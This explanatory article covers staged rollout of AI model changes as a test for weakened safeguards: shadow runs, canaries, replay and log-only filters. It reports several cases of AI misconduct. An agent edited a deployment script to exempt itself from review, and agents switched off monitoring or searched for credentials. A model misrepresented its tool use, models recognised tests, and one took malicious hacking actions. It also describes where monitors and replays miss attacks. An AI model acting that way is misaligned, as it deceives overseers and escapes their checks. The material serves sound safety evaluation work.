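# Staged Rollout of AI Model Changes: Shadow Runs, Canaries, Feature Flags and Rollback as Tests for Weakened Safeguards

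## What a staged rollout is and what a safeguard regression is

A staged rollout is a way of changing a running software service in steps. The operator tries the new version on copied traffic, gives it to a small group of users, waits, widens the group, and returns everyone to the old version if the measurements worsen. Software companies, which also call this progressive delivery, adopted it because their own changes often cause failures. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services, traces most of Google's incidents to new code or new configuration.

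Companies that run AI products can release changes to them in the same way. A *model change* is any change that can alter what an AI product outputs or does. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop harmful output or action, such as the refusals a model learned in training, a filter that inspects its answers, or a limit on the tools it can use. A *safeguard regression* occurs when a safeguard works less well after a model change than before it. The regression is often an unintended side effect of a change meant to make the product faster or more obliging. It is harder to know whether a staged rollout will reveal a safeguard regression before everyone has the new version than whether it will reveal a crash.

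### One change, stage by stage

Suppose a company's chat assistant too often ignores instructions about format and length, so its engineers train the model further to follow instructions more closely. The model now in use is the *baseline*, and the newly trained one is the *candidate*. The candidate passes the company's tests, but tests never cover everything real users do, so the engineers do not release it to everyone at once.

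Engineers begin with a *shadow run*, which Google calls traffic teeing. The system copies incoming requests and sends them to both the baseline and the candidate model. Users receive only the baseline's answers, so the candidate's answers can't harm them. The engineers either discard the candidate's answers or compare them with the baseline's.

The next stage is the *canary*, the small share of users or requests that receives the candidate first. (It is named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas.) A typical share is 1% to 5% of traffic, according to arc42, a reference site on software architecture. Google gives an example in which the new version fails 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail instead of 20%. But a 1% error rate across the whole service can be mistaken for noise. The engineers therefore need a control group that stays on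 the baseline, and they need to read the measurements for the two groups separately.

That control group should match the canary as closely as possible. arc42 recommends either a baseline group of equal size or a comparison of rates instead of raw totals. The groups should also run at the same time. If the company switched everyone to the new model on Monday and compared Monday with Sunday, it couldn't separate the effect of the model from the effect of comparing a working day with a weekend.

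The candidate then stays at this stage for a *soak period*, a minimum time before it goes to more users. Its length depends partly on how often the company releases. A team that ships once a week can run a canary for several days, but a team that ships twenty times a day needs a shorter one. If the soak period covers only a quiet night, it will miss faults that appear under heavy load. When the soak period ends without trouble, the engineers raise the share of users, perhaps to 10%, then to half, then to everyone. Google suggests relying on the plainest signals, crashes and failed requests, at the smallest stage and adding subtler measurements as the group grows.

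A *feature flag*, a switch that can be changed without a new software release, often decides which users get which version or setting. It sets the version or setting for each user inside one running copy of a service, which suits small changes such as a new line in the model's instructions. A router can instead split traffic between two copies of the service.

If a measurement crosses a limit that the engineers set in advance, called the *rollback trigger*, the rollout stops and they perform a *rollback*, which returns users to the baseline. Both versions are still running, so the engineers do this by redirecting traffic, which can take under a minute. arc42 suggests rehearsing a rollback by deploying a deliberately faulty build and checking that the automation withdraws it. A rollback does not remove anything the candidate has already written to a shared database. The alternative is a *roll-forward*,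 in which engineers repair the fault with a further change while users are still exposed to it.

There is some evidence that staged rollout is worth the effort for ordinary software. Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis* reports an estimate by Waze, the traffic navigation app, that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services. This is a company's estimate about its own outages, so it provides little evidence about safeguards. Vendors sell the same tools for AI. AWS's *Deployment guardrails for updating models in production* describes canaries, soak periods and automatic rollback for machine-learning models. The damage it mentions is downtime, slow responses and high error rates, but a model can give dangerous answers without causing any of these.

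### A canary is not an A/B test

Google's chapter calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and both methods divide users into groups, serve each group a different version, and compare the results. *Canary Release* (2014), an article on the software developer Martin Fowler's site, nevertheless advises against conflating them. A canary is used to detect problems and regressions, while an A/B test is used to test a hypothesis, usually about which variant users prefer or use more. An A/B test may need days to reach statistical significance, but operators would like a canary to finish in minutes or hours. Running both on the same traffic can also spoil the results.

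Operators of AI products have another reason to keep canaries separate from A/B tests. Ordinary users and attackers both dislike being refused, so a candidate with a weaker safeguard may win an A/B test because it refuses less. A canary is meant to show whether the candidate is worse than the baseline at something the operator wants to protect, and user preference cannot measure that.

### The kinds of model change

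An AI product has several parts that an operator can change separately:

- The weights, meaning the numbers inside the model that training sets. A new model replaces them all; further training adjusts them.
- The system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of each conversation.
- The safety filter, a separate classifier that inspects requests or answers and can block them or send them to another model.
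- The settings, such as how much randomness goes into each answer, how long the model may reason, and which tools it may use.
- The serving software, which assembles the prompt, runs the model and hands the answer to the filter.

Safeguards can be in any of these parts or depend on them. For example, an engineer might speed up the product by adding a time limit after which answers go out unfiltered. Or an engineer might change the code that shortens long conversations so that it cuts the oldest text first, including the system prompt. Either change weakens a safeguard without changing the weights, the wording of the prompt or the filter.

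### How a safeguard weakens by accident

Researchers have studied further training most closely. In one experiment, *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. The training used LoRA, which reduces computation by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of new ones. Both models became substantially less safe even though the material had nothing to do with harm, but the loss was smaller than after training on openly harmful material. The paper's explanation is that learning a task can disturb the internal structure on which refusals depend.

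*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) describes the damage more exactly, in models that take sound as input. Harmless training suppressed the models' refusals but not their internal detection of harm, so they answered requests they had detected as harmful. Commercial developers usually train for refusals alongside other skills and test again afterwards, so losses this large probably do not occur in their products.

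Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) directly compared successive versions of commercial models in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. They used 726 prompts written by 26 professional red teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) to draw out harmful answers. They gave the same prompts to four models and later to the models' successors, and human annotators rated the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The *attack success rate*, the share of attempts to defeat a safeguard that succeed, rose from GPT-4o to GPT-5 and from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell for Mistral's Pixtral models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused less often. Ford and colleagues used the developers' public interfaces, so they could not see what had changed inside the models. A new model generation is also a much larger change than most rollouts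 involve.

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) is more reassuring. Its audit found that refusal behaviour varies less within a family of models than between families, even over several generations. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, unsafe output on ToxiGen, a test set about demographic groups, stayed below 0.12%. The two findings are compatible because Ford and colleagues used prompts that experts had written to defeat safeguards, and a model can remain steady on a standard test while failing on those prompts. A rollout also nearly always compares a baseline with a candidate from the same family, where a doubling of a small rate is serious even if it is tiny compared with the gap between two companies' models.

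Adding a line to a system prompt can displace an existing instruction, because a model takes all its instructions together. *Enmo Safety* (2026) describes an automated loop that proposed new clauses for the instructions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and tested each before accepting it. The loop accepted two clauses, both aimed at reducing needless refusals. It rejected two others that would each have raised the share of unsafe answers, one to 2.2% and the other to 3.3%. These figures are rough, since they represent two or three answers on a test set of about 90 items.

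Some operators also use the prompt to make up for weaknesses in the weights. Anthropic found some regressions in how its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with them by updating the claude.ai system prompt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, and that the safety instructions in the claude.ai prompt improved its answers. Those instructions are therefore a safeguard, and someone who later shortens the prompt to save money or soften its tone may remove protection without knowing that the model needed it.

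A filter can weaken when its operator retunes it for usefulness. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a biology filter so broad that it caught almost every biology question and sent it to a less capable model. In August 2026 the company rewrote the filter's rules and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the diversions by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new filter still generally triggers on harmful content, and it has reported no regression. Such a change is risky because letting more harmless questions through also lets through some harmful ones that resemble them, unless the filter has become better at telling the two apart. Anthropic believes, based on its own tests, that the new filter is better at this.

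Most of these changes were meant to reduce refusals or had that effect, probably because users complain when a safeguard wrongly blocks them, while attackers who get past one keep quiet. Operators therefore mostly hear that their safeguards are too strict.

### A documented case: Gemini 2.5 Flash

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports a regression from the model's predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on automated tests that count violations of Google's content policies. The violation rate of the April 2025 preview was 4.1 percentage points higher on text prompts and 9.6 points higher on prompts with images. For the general release in June, the increases were 8.7 and 12.9 points. The card gives only these differences, not the underlying rates.

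Google DeepMind explained that it had trained the model to follow instructions better, which raised its instruction-following score by 33.5 points, and that newer models were more willing to answer requests that older ones had wrongly refused. Staff who read the flagged answers judged them overwhelmingly to be false alarms or "not egregious", mostly sexually suggestive or hateful material that users had explicitly requested for creative work. Evaluators outside the development team, using prompts the developers had not seen, found safety similar to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Some of the measured increase may therefore come from the automated grader. The tests measured the content of answers, not resistance to determined attackers, so the case is evidence about security only by analogy.

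Later versions scored better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) reports violation rates 3.1 points lower on text and 2.3 points lower on images than for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a further fall of 3.9 points on text. These figures can't be added together to show a return to the level of 2.0 Flash, because Google revises its tests between cards and warns that results from different cards are not directly comparable.

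The preview was an early stage of the rollout, and it already scored worse than the predecessor. The general release scored worse still. It went ahead because people had looked at the failures and found them tolerable, so more stages would not have changed the decision.

### What differs from ordinary software

A conventional program normally does the same thing when given the same input in the same state. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and give a harmful answer to the same request later, even if nothing has changed. A single bad answer from the candidate is weak evidence of a regression, since the baseline might have given it too. Engineers have to compare how often each version gives bad answers, and those rates also vary. Google DeepMind expects variation in its automated safety results even in normal circumstances.

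The failure is also hard to detect. Existing monitoring catches the error codes and slow responses that a broken program produces, but when a safeguard breaks, the user receives a quick, well-written answer and every ordinary measurement records a success. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter its users. That update failed in the same way, though the problem was one of behaviour and not of security. To notice such failures, an operator needs a *grader*, an automated system, usually another language model, that labels outputs as acceptable or not. Graders make mistakes, as the false alarms in the Gemini results show.

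The largest difference is that attackers choose their inputs. A canary relies on its traffic resembling later traffic, which is roughly true for most software faults because users run into them by chance. Attackers search for a request that works and repeat it, and they may not have found it while the candidate was serving 1% of users. Google's simple model of canary risk, in which damage grows in proportion to the traffic exposed, covers only availability, and a footnote excludes incidents such as a data leak. A successful attack is closer to a data leak, because one answer can do lasting harm and a method that works once can spread to other attackers within hours.

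### An invented service with round numbers

A made-up example shows how these differences affect a rollout. Suppose an AI service handles 10 million conversations a day and one in 1,000 is an attack on a safeguard. A bad model change raises the attack success rate from a baseline of 5% to 10%.

| Per day | Whole service | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Attacks | 10,000 | 100 |
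| Successful attacks at 5% (baseline) | 500 | 5 |
| Successful attacks at 10% (after the bad change) | 1,000 | 10 |

The share of attacks is an assumption, and real services will differ widely. The success rates are in a realistic range. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) measured 2.72% for Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% for its successor, Fable 5.1, on the same set of harmful requests. He used a different attacking model in each round and did not include the live product's filters, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The example also assumes a constant number of attacks, which favors the operator, because news of a weaker safeguard would attract more.

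A canary limits the damage from the bad change just as it does for ordinary faults. Releasing the change to everyone causes 500 additional successful attacks a day, while releasing it to 1% of users causes about five. But the change is harder to detect. In Google's example, the faulty version failed one request in five. Here, harmful answers to attackers rise from one conversation in 20,000 to one in 10,000, and no server reports an error. Whether five extra cases can be distinguished from chance depends on the sample size.

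## Comparing old and new models on copied traffic

A shadow run keeps the candidate's answers away from users. It also lets engineers give both versions the same requests, whereas in a canary each user sees only one version. The drawback is that users wrote those requests to the old model. This matters little for detecting changes in everyday behaviour, but a good deal for finding weaknesses that attackers would exploit.

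### Live mirroring and replay

A shadow run on requests copied as they arrive, like the one described earlier, is called *live mirroring*. In *replay*, engineers instead have the candidate answer conversations that the service recorded days or weeks earlier.

Live mirroring can run the candidate on the same software that will later serve users, under the same load. It can therefore reveal faults outside the model, such as a safety filter that times out when the system is busy. Replay often runs on separate research systems and tends to miss such faults, but engineers can use it while a candidate is still in development. They can run it at night on idle machines, repeat it, and give several candidates exactly the same conversations.

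Neither form can show how a conversation with the candidate would continue, because the user's later messages respond to the baseline. Suppose a user asks how to open a lock without a key, the baseline asks whose lock it is, and the user says it is their own. If the candidate would have answered straight away, the user would not have sent that reply. Engineers therefore usually keep the conversation up to a certain message and have the candidate write only the next answer.

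A grader then labels the answers. It usually checks each answer separately against a written rule, and the engineers compare how often the two versions break the rule. It can also compare both answers to the same request and pick the worse one, which is more sensitive to small differences but doesn't show how often either version fails. The engineers should also rerun the baseline in the test system. Its recorded answers came from the live product, so if they were compared directly with the candidate's test answers, the engineers couldn't separate differences between the models from differences between the systems.

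The main cost is computing. If both models are equally expensive to run, mirroring every request roughly doubles the cost of generating answers, so an operator may prefer to mirror a sample. Grading can also add a lot. If an operator replays 200,000 conversations and a grader uses a separate call to check each new answer for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, grading takes four million calls, or eight million if the baseline model also generates new answers to be graded.

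Live mirroring and replay also both use private conversations for something other than answering the user. With live mirroring, an operator could delete the text as soon as the grader has labelled it, but replay needs stored conversations, so it depends on what users have allowed the operator to keep and reuse.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI has published a detailed test of replay. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced the method in June under the name Deployment Simulation. The company's researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, gave the full design and results. The method works as follows:

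1. Engineers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the baseline. For each one they keep the *prefix*, which is everything up to and including that message, and delete what came after.
2. The candidate writes the next answer in an environment as close to the real product as the engineers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
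4. The engineers add anything important to their list, write instructions for a grader for each item, and freeze those instructions.
5. The graders label the simulated answers. The share with a given fault is the forecast of how often that fault will occur after release.
6. After release, the same graders label a sample of the candidate's real answers, and the engineers compare the result with the forecast.

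The random draw in step 1 is the main difference from ordinary safety tests, which use prompts chosen for their difficulty. If a model fails a tenth of those difficult prompts, the operator still can't estimate how many users will meet a failure. Freezing the graders also matters because engineers could otherwise adjust them after release to make the forecast look right.

Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in the GPT-5 series (GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.4), using only the versions that reason before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or how the model treats vulnerable users, such as producing hateful material, helping with violent crime, or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search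 results, and are evidence about safeguards only by analogy.

Privacy rules limited the researchers to ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Software removed names and other identifying details before the researchers used the conversations. They left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise customers, and API users. For technical reasons, they also left out conversations with attached files.

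Removing personal details can distort the measurements. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts in a later replay, but OpenAI suspects that its de-identification software caused some false alarms.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Before a rollout, engineers mostly want to know whether the candidate will be worse than the baseline. Williams and colleagues compared their method, Deployment Simulation, with an existing OpenAI test made up of difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. They compared the two on nine content categories across three model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Three of the six errors by the difficult prompts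 concerned extremist content. No model had failed any of the prompts in that category, so the test could not show a change.

Eight of the 13 changes were increases, which is what a safeguard regression would look like, and the simulation predicted seven of them. It missed a rise in disallowed sexual content from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, when the real rate went from 53 to 89 per 100,000 answers but the simulated rate fell. For the 14 changes smaller than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, which is hardly better than chance. An operator could reasonably act on a large predicted change but not on a small one.

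The method also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI measures the error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and the real rate by the smaller, and the median error was 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast is therefore about 15 or 6.7. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than that and some were much worse:

| Bad answers per 100,000 | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
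|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though the real rate tripled. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 21 times too low. It implied a steep fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, but the behaviour tripled.

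The forecasts were also too low in eight of the eleven content categories. When testing safeguards, underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may let a regression through, while overestimates lead to some extra investigation by engineers.

### Comparison with a forecast of no change

The researchers also set their method against the simplest possible forecast, that every rate will stay where it was with the previous model. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real outcome. If a forecast gives each answer a probability *p* of being bad, and *K* of *N* real answers turn out bad, the score is

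−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. Deployment Simulation had the better score in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse, so it showed no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change.

This is a weaker result than the 12 out of 13, but it should not worry an operator much. GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change was close to correct there, but such a forecast can never predict a regression. The simulation's error was smaller than that forecast's in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and in only three of the other nine.

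A more serious caveat is that OpenAI did not have the forecasts used in the main results when it decided to release GPT-5.4. The team publicly registered predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, the team improved the simulation software and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before any of its members looked at the real outcomes. The main results use the April predictions.

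The choice between the March and April forecasts affects the comparison with difficult prompts. The simulation's advantage in predicting rates could easily have been luck with the March forecasts (p = 0.13), but it appeared statistically strong with the April forecasts (p = 0.006). The April result became marginal (p = 0.047) after the team corrected an error that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. Because they made that correction after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues do not count the result as confirmation. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

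The search for new misbehaviour has been tested less. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found afterwards that their audit of simulated answers would have revealed it before release. It was the only new type of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so this one success is weak evidence that the audit would find rarer problems.

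### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product or because users have started asking for different things. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real traffic. Those prefixes matched the real requests, so any gap between the simulated and real rates had to come from the environment. They then compared this run with the original forecast, which used the same model and environment but took its prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. Any difference between the two runs had to come from the prefixes.

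Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating answers with different software from the live product, which they have since addressed.

This finding is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can repair a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask next. But it is also a reason for caution about safeguards that depend on the serving software. If the replay system assembles prompts or calls tools differently from the live product, it can miss a regression in those parts.

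Changes in what users ask for had a smaller effect, but they complicate any comparison over time. The rate of a misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between models, although OpenAI was also updating the system prompt during those weeks. An operator who compares last month's baseline with this month's candidate may therefore mistake variation over time for a difference between the models. Using the most recent conversations should help.

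Running both versions on the same prefixes also helps, because errors that affect both then partly cancel out. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model, OpenAI compared simulations of that model and GPT-5.5, and predicted that the new model would claim to have finished unfinished work about 30% less often. OpenAI also simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, and the median error was again 1.5, so the environment was still imperfect.

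According to the same card, OpenAI could not do this final check for GPT-5.5. It had changed its simulation software too much since publishing its forecasts in April to compare them fairly with what happened. It promised to prioritize such checks for future models. For now, the evidence for the method's accuracy in ChatGPT comes mainly from the GPT-5.4 study.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

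A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users, which would make its safeguards look stronger than they are. OpenAI has reported that this awareness has already influenced some alignment test results. Replaying copied traffic should reduce the problem, because the prompts come from real users and contain few signs of a test.

Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each one came from real use or from a test. The copy classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests. It classified 99% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, including coding problems, mathematics exams and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception.

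The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 27% of the deception scenarios. Conventional tests are still needed for dangers that ordinary users seldom provoke, but a good score on them is weaker evidence about behaviour after release.

### Agents and simulated tools

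Shadow runs are dangerous with agents, which are models that use tools to do things like run commands, edit files or send messages. If engineers replay a request to delete an old database, a candidate with real tools might delete whatever is there now. With live mirroring, the baseline and the candidate would both send the same email or make the same payment. Engineers also usually can't restore every outside system to its state at the time of the original request.

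OpenAI's solution is to have another language model invent the tools' responses. When the candidate issues a command, this *tool simulator* writes what the tool would probably have returned. It works from the following material:

- the original conversation, so that an identical command gets the identical result
- a copy of the program code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can run some commands for real
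- a database of past commands and the responses they produced
- read-only access to some network services

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. They showed another language model, acting as judge, one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked it which was real. Without the extra material, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The team had spent eight rounds tuning the simulator and the judge against each other, so this may be a best case. OpenAI reports about 42% for its two latest models, although it used a newer model as the judge.

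A simulated response can be plausible but wrong. If the simulator grants access that the real system would have refused, the agent is never blocked, so the test can't show whether it would have tried to get around the refusal.

The method has nevertheless produced one useful warning. OpenAI grades agents' misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as switching off a monitoring system. The simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When employees began using the model, OpenAI saw increases of a similar size. Some of the prefixes came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was only partly a forecast. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that the absolute rates were low and advising users to supervise its work. As with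 Gemini 2.5 Flash, the developer knew about the regression and judged it tolerable.

In September 2026 OpenAI repeated the exercise for its next flagship model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags at severity 3 on 54,218 employee tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. But flags for searching for credentials became more common. In one flagged case, a rule allowed new code to go live only from a reviewed branch, and Astra edited the deployment script to exempt itself.

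Astra was also more likely to recognise the simulation. Its reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from a mix of models, so the last comparison is rough. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. However, this excludes only tasks where a model put its suspicion into words. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, notes that Astra verbalises less than its predecessors, so its true rate of awareness may be higher.

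All these counts depend on a monitor that labels the agent's actions, and it is better at finding familiar problems than new ones. In April, OpenAI tested the monitor on 21 real cases that staff had rated as severity 3, and it caught 97.6% of them over repeated runs. OpenAI then removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions to simulate unforeseen misbehaviour. The monitor still rated 95% of the cases at severity 2 or higher, but fewer than half at severity 3. At that time OpenAI's reviewers mainly read cases at severity 3 and 4, so they might have missed more than half of these new problems.

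### A version for outside auditors

Only the developer has recent conversations with its own products, so an outside auditor cannot run Deployment Simulation in its original form. OpenAI's researchers therefore tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users who contributed them got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to publication.

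Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 write new final answers to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT traffic. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would show a given misbehaviour less often. That is better than chance but too unreliable for deciding whether a particular update has weakened a safeguard.

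Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, looked more closely at where the public data fails, using five models and 19 categories. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of those in their sample had no more than two user messages. Auditors also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the dishonesty categories only from 3.6 to 4.0, but forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

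With public data, though, anyone can put the same questions to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four developers and 10,000 WildChat prompts, using an OpenAI model as the judge. Eleven of the models had also been ranked using Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for probing models with invented high-risk scenarios, and the two rankings almost matched. Sheahan and Carroll are unsure why. Answers to WildChat prompts may reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect everyday faults. If the second explanation is right, the agreement is not evidence about how well the models resist attack.

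### What replay can show about attackers

The evidence so far concerns how models respond to mostly ordinary users, but replay also has some value against attackers. Real traffic contains attacks, and if the baseline consistently refused one and the candidate complies with it, the engineers have found a regression. They can also collect known attacks and replay them. OpenAI did this with Astra, using jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) that testers had found in earlier rounds.

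Recorded attacks tend to make the candidate look safer than it is, because attackers developed them against an older model. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra on a fixed set of attack prompts, and calls this expected, since the prompts were designed to break earlier models. A candidate with safeguards as weak as the older models' could do well on such a set just because it has different weaknesses. OpenAI believes that Astra's high scores reflect better training, and it has other evidence for that.

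A recorded attacker also can't react to a new answer. Suppose someone tried five approaches on the baseline and it refused each time. The candidate receives the whole exchange, including five refusals that appear to be its own, which may well make it more likely to refuse again. If it gives a hesitant, partial answer that a live attacker would exploit with the next message, the replay ends there. OpenAI tests for this separately, with automated attackers that adapt over several turns. The model passes only if it withstands every attempt in a given budget.

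Replay normally generates one answer per prefix, so it also understates the risk from attackers who keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of working, a single attempt will probably fail, but someone who makes 15 attempts has a 79% chance of succeeding at least once.

The privacy rules remove some of the most relevant traffic. An attacker who wants to avoid attention can use a temporary chat, refuse permission for data use, or work through the API, and Williams and colleagues excluded all three. They also left out attached files, which excludes attacks that hide instructions in a document. These exclusions make sense for studying typical users, but they probably remove a larger share of attackers than of other users.

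Many attacks are also too rare to show up reliably in a replay. OpenAI does not expect its method, as tested, to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The harmful answers in the invented service described earlier were more common than that. The bad change raised them from one conversation in 20,000 to one in 10,000, so a replay of 200,000 conversations might contain 20 instead of 10. But if the regression affected only requests for help with biological weapons, and these appeared once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million would probably contain none.

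Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting the rates afterwards. This would help with rare requests that users have already made, but not with new kinds of attack that become worthwhile because the candidate can do something new.

Whether replay covers all of a product's safeguards depends on how the operator sets it up. OpenAI's published estimates of harmful content from GPT-5.5 describe the model alone, without the filters and other protections around it, so OpenAI expects the real rates to be lower. Replaying traffic through the model alone can show that it has become less willing to refuse, but not that a filter has stopped working. Sheahan and Carroll ran their tests with OpenAI's other protections in place. Operators can also run a new filter on live traffic without letting it block anything.

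The Astra card also describes a very different test, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), the model took malicious actions such as attacking open-source software outside the exercise. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might behave differently in a real one. Even so, the rate was far above that in the replay of ordinary coding work, where 0.063% of tasks produced severe flags of any kind. A replay can only repeat requests that people have made, and OpenAI's employees had rarely, if ever, given their coding agent a task like the hacking exercises.

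## Running a new safety filter without letting it block

An operator may also change the safeguard itself, such as by replacing a safety filter that blocks too many harmless questions, costs too much to run, or misses a new kind of attack. Live traffic is a better test of a new filter than of a new model. A filter only classifies text, so the new one can run on the same conversations as the old one, whereas a new model's answers would have drawn different replies from users.

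### Log-only operation

In *log-only operation*, both filters inspect each live conversation, but only the old one can block anything. The system only records the new filter's verdict and, usually, its score. Users notice no difference, so engineers can run the new filter this way for weeks, even if it turns out to be badly wrong. If the scores are recorded, engineers can also calculate later how many conversations a stricter or looser threshold would have blocked.

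Web security engineers use the same method. A web application firewall inspects requests to a website and blocks those that match rules describing known attacks. The firewall sold by AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a *count mode*, in which a rule records matching requests without blocking them. AWS advises customers to test changes in a staging environment and then in count mode on real traffic. It then tells them to check the matches for false alarms, make exceptions, and turn on blocking one rule at a time.

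Count mode tends to overstate how often rules will match. AWS explains that blocking a request ends its inspection, whereas a counted request goes on to later rules, which may also match it. Similarly, if a new filter blocked the third message in a long conversation with an AI model, the user might give up. In log-only mode the conversation continues, and the filter may flag the next five messages too. Engineers get a fairer estimate if they count only the first flag in each conversation.

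The old filter has to keep blocking during the trial. AWS's *Testing and tuning* warns that switching an existing blocking rule to count mode exposes a site to attacks that the rule used to stop. Keeping the old filter on slightly distorts the comparison. If it cuts off an answer halfway, the new filter receives only that half and may appear to miss harmful text that the model never wrote.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a flag meant for internal use disabled the filters on platforms where outside contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate them. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters there neither blocked biological weapons content nor recorded what they would have caught. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' messages, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. All but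 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. With a working log, they could have reviewed such cases as they arose instead of searching 133 million exchanges afterwards.

### Comparing the two filters' verdicts

Each conversation receives two verdicts, so it falls into one of four cells. Suppose an operator runs a new filter in log-only operation on 10 million conversations, with these invented results:

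| | New filter would block | New filter would pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter blocked | 4,000 | 6,000 (newly allowed) | 10,000 |
| Old filter passed | 2,000 (newly blocked) | 9,988,000 | 9,990,000 |
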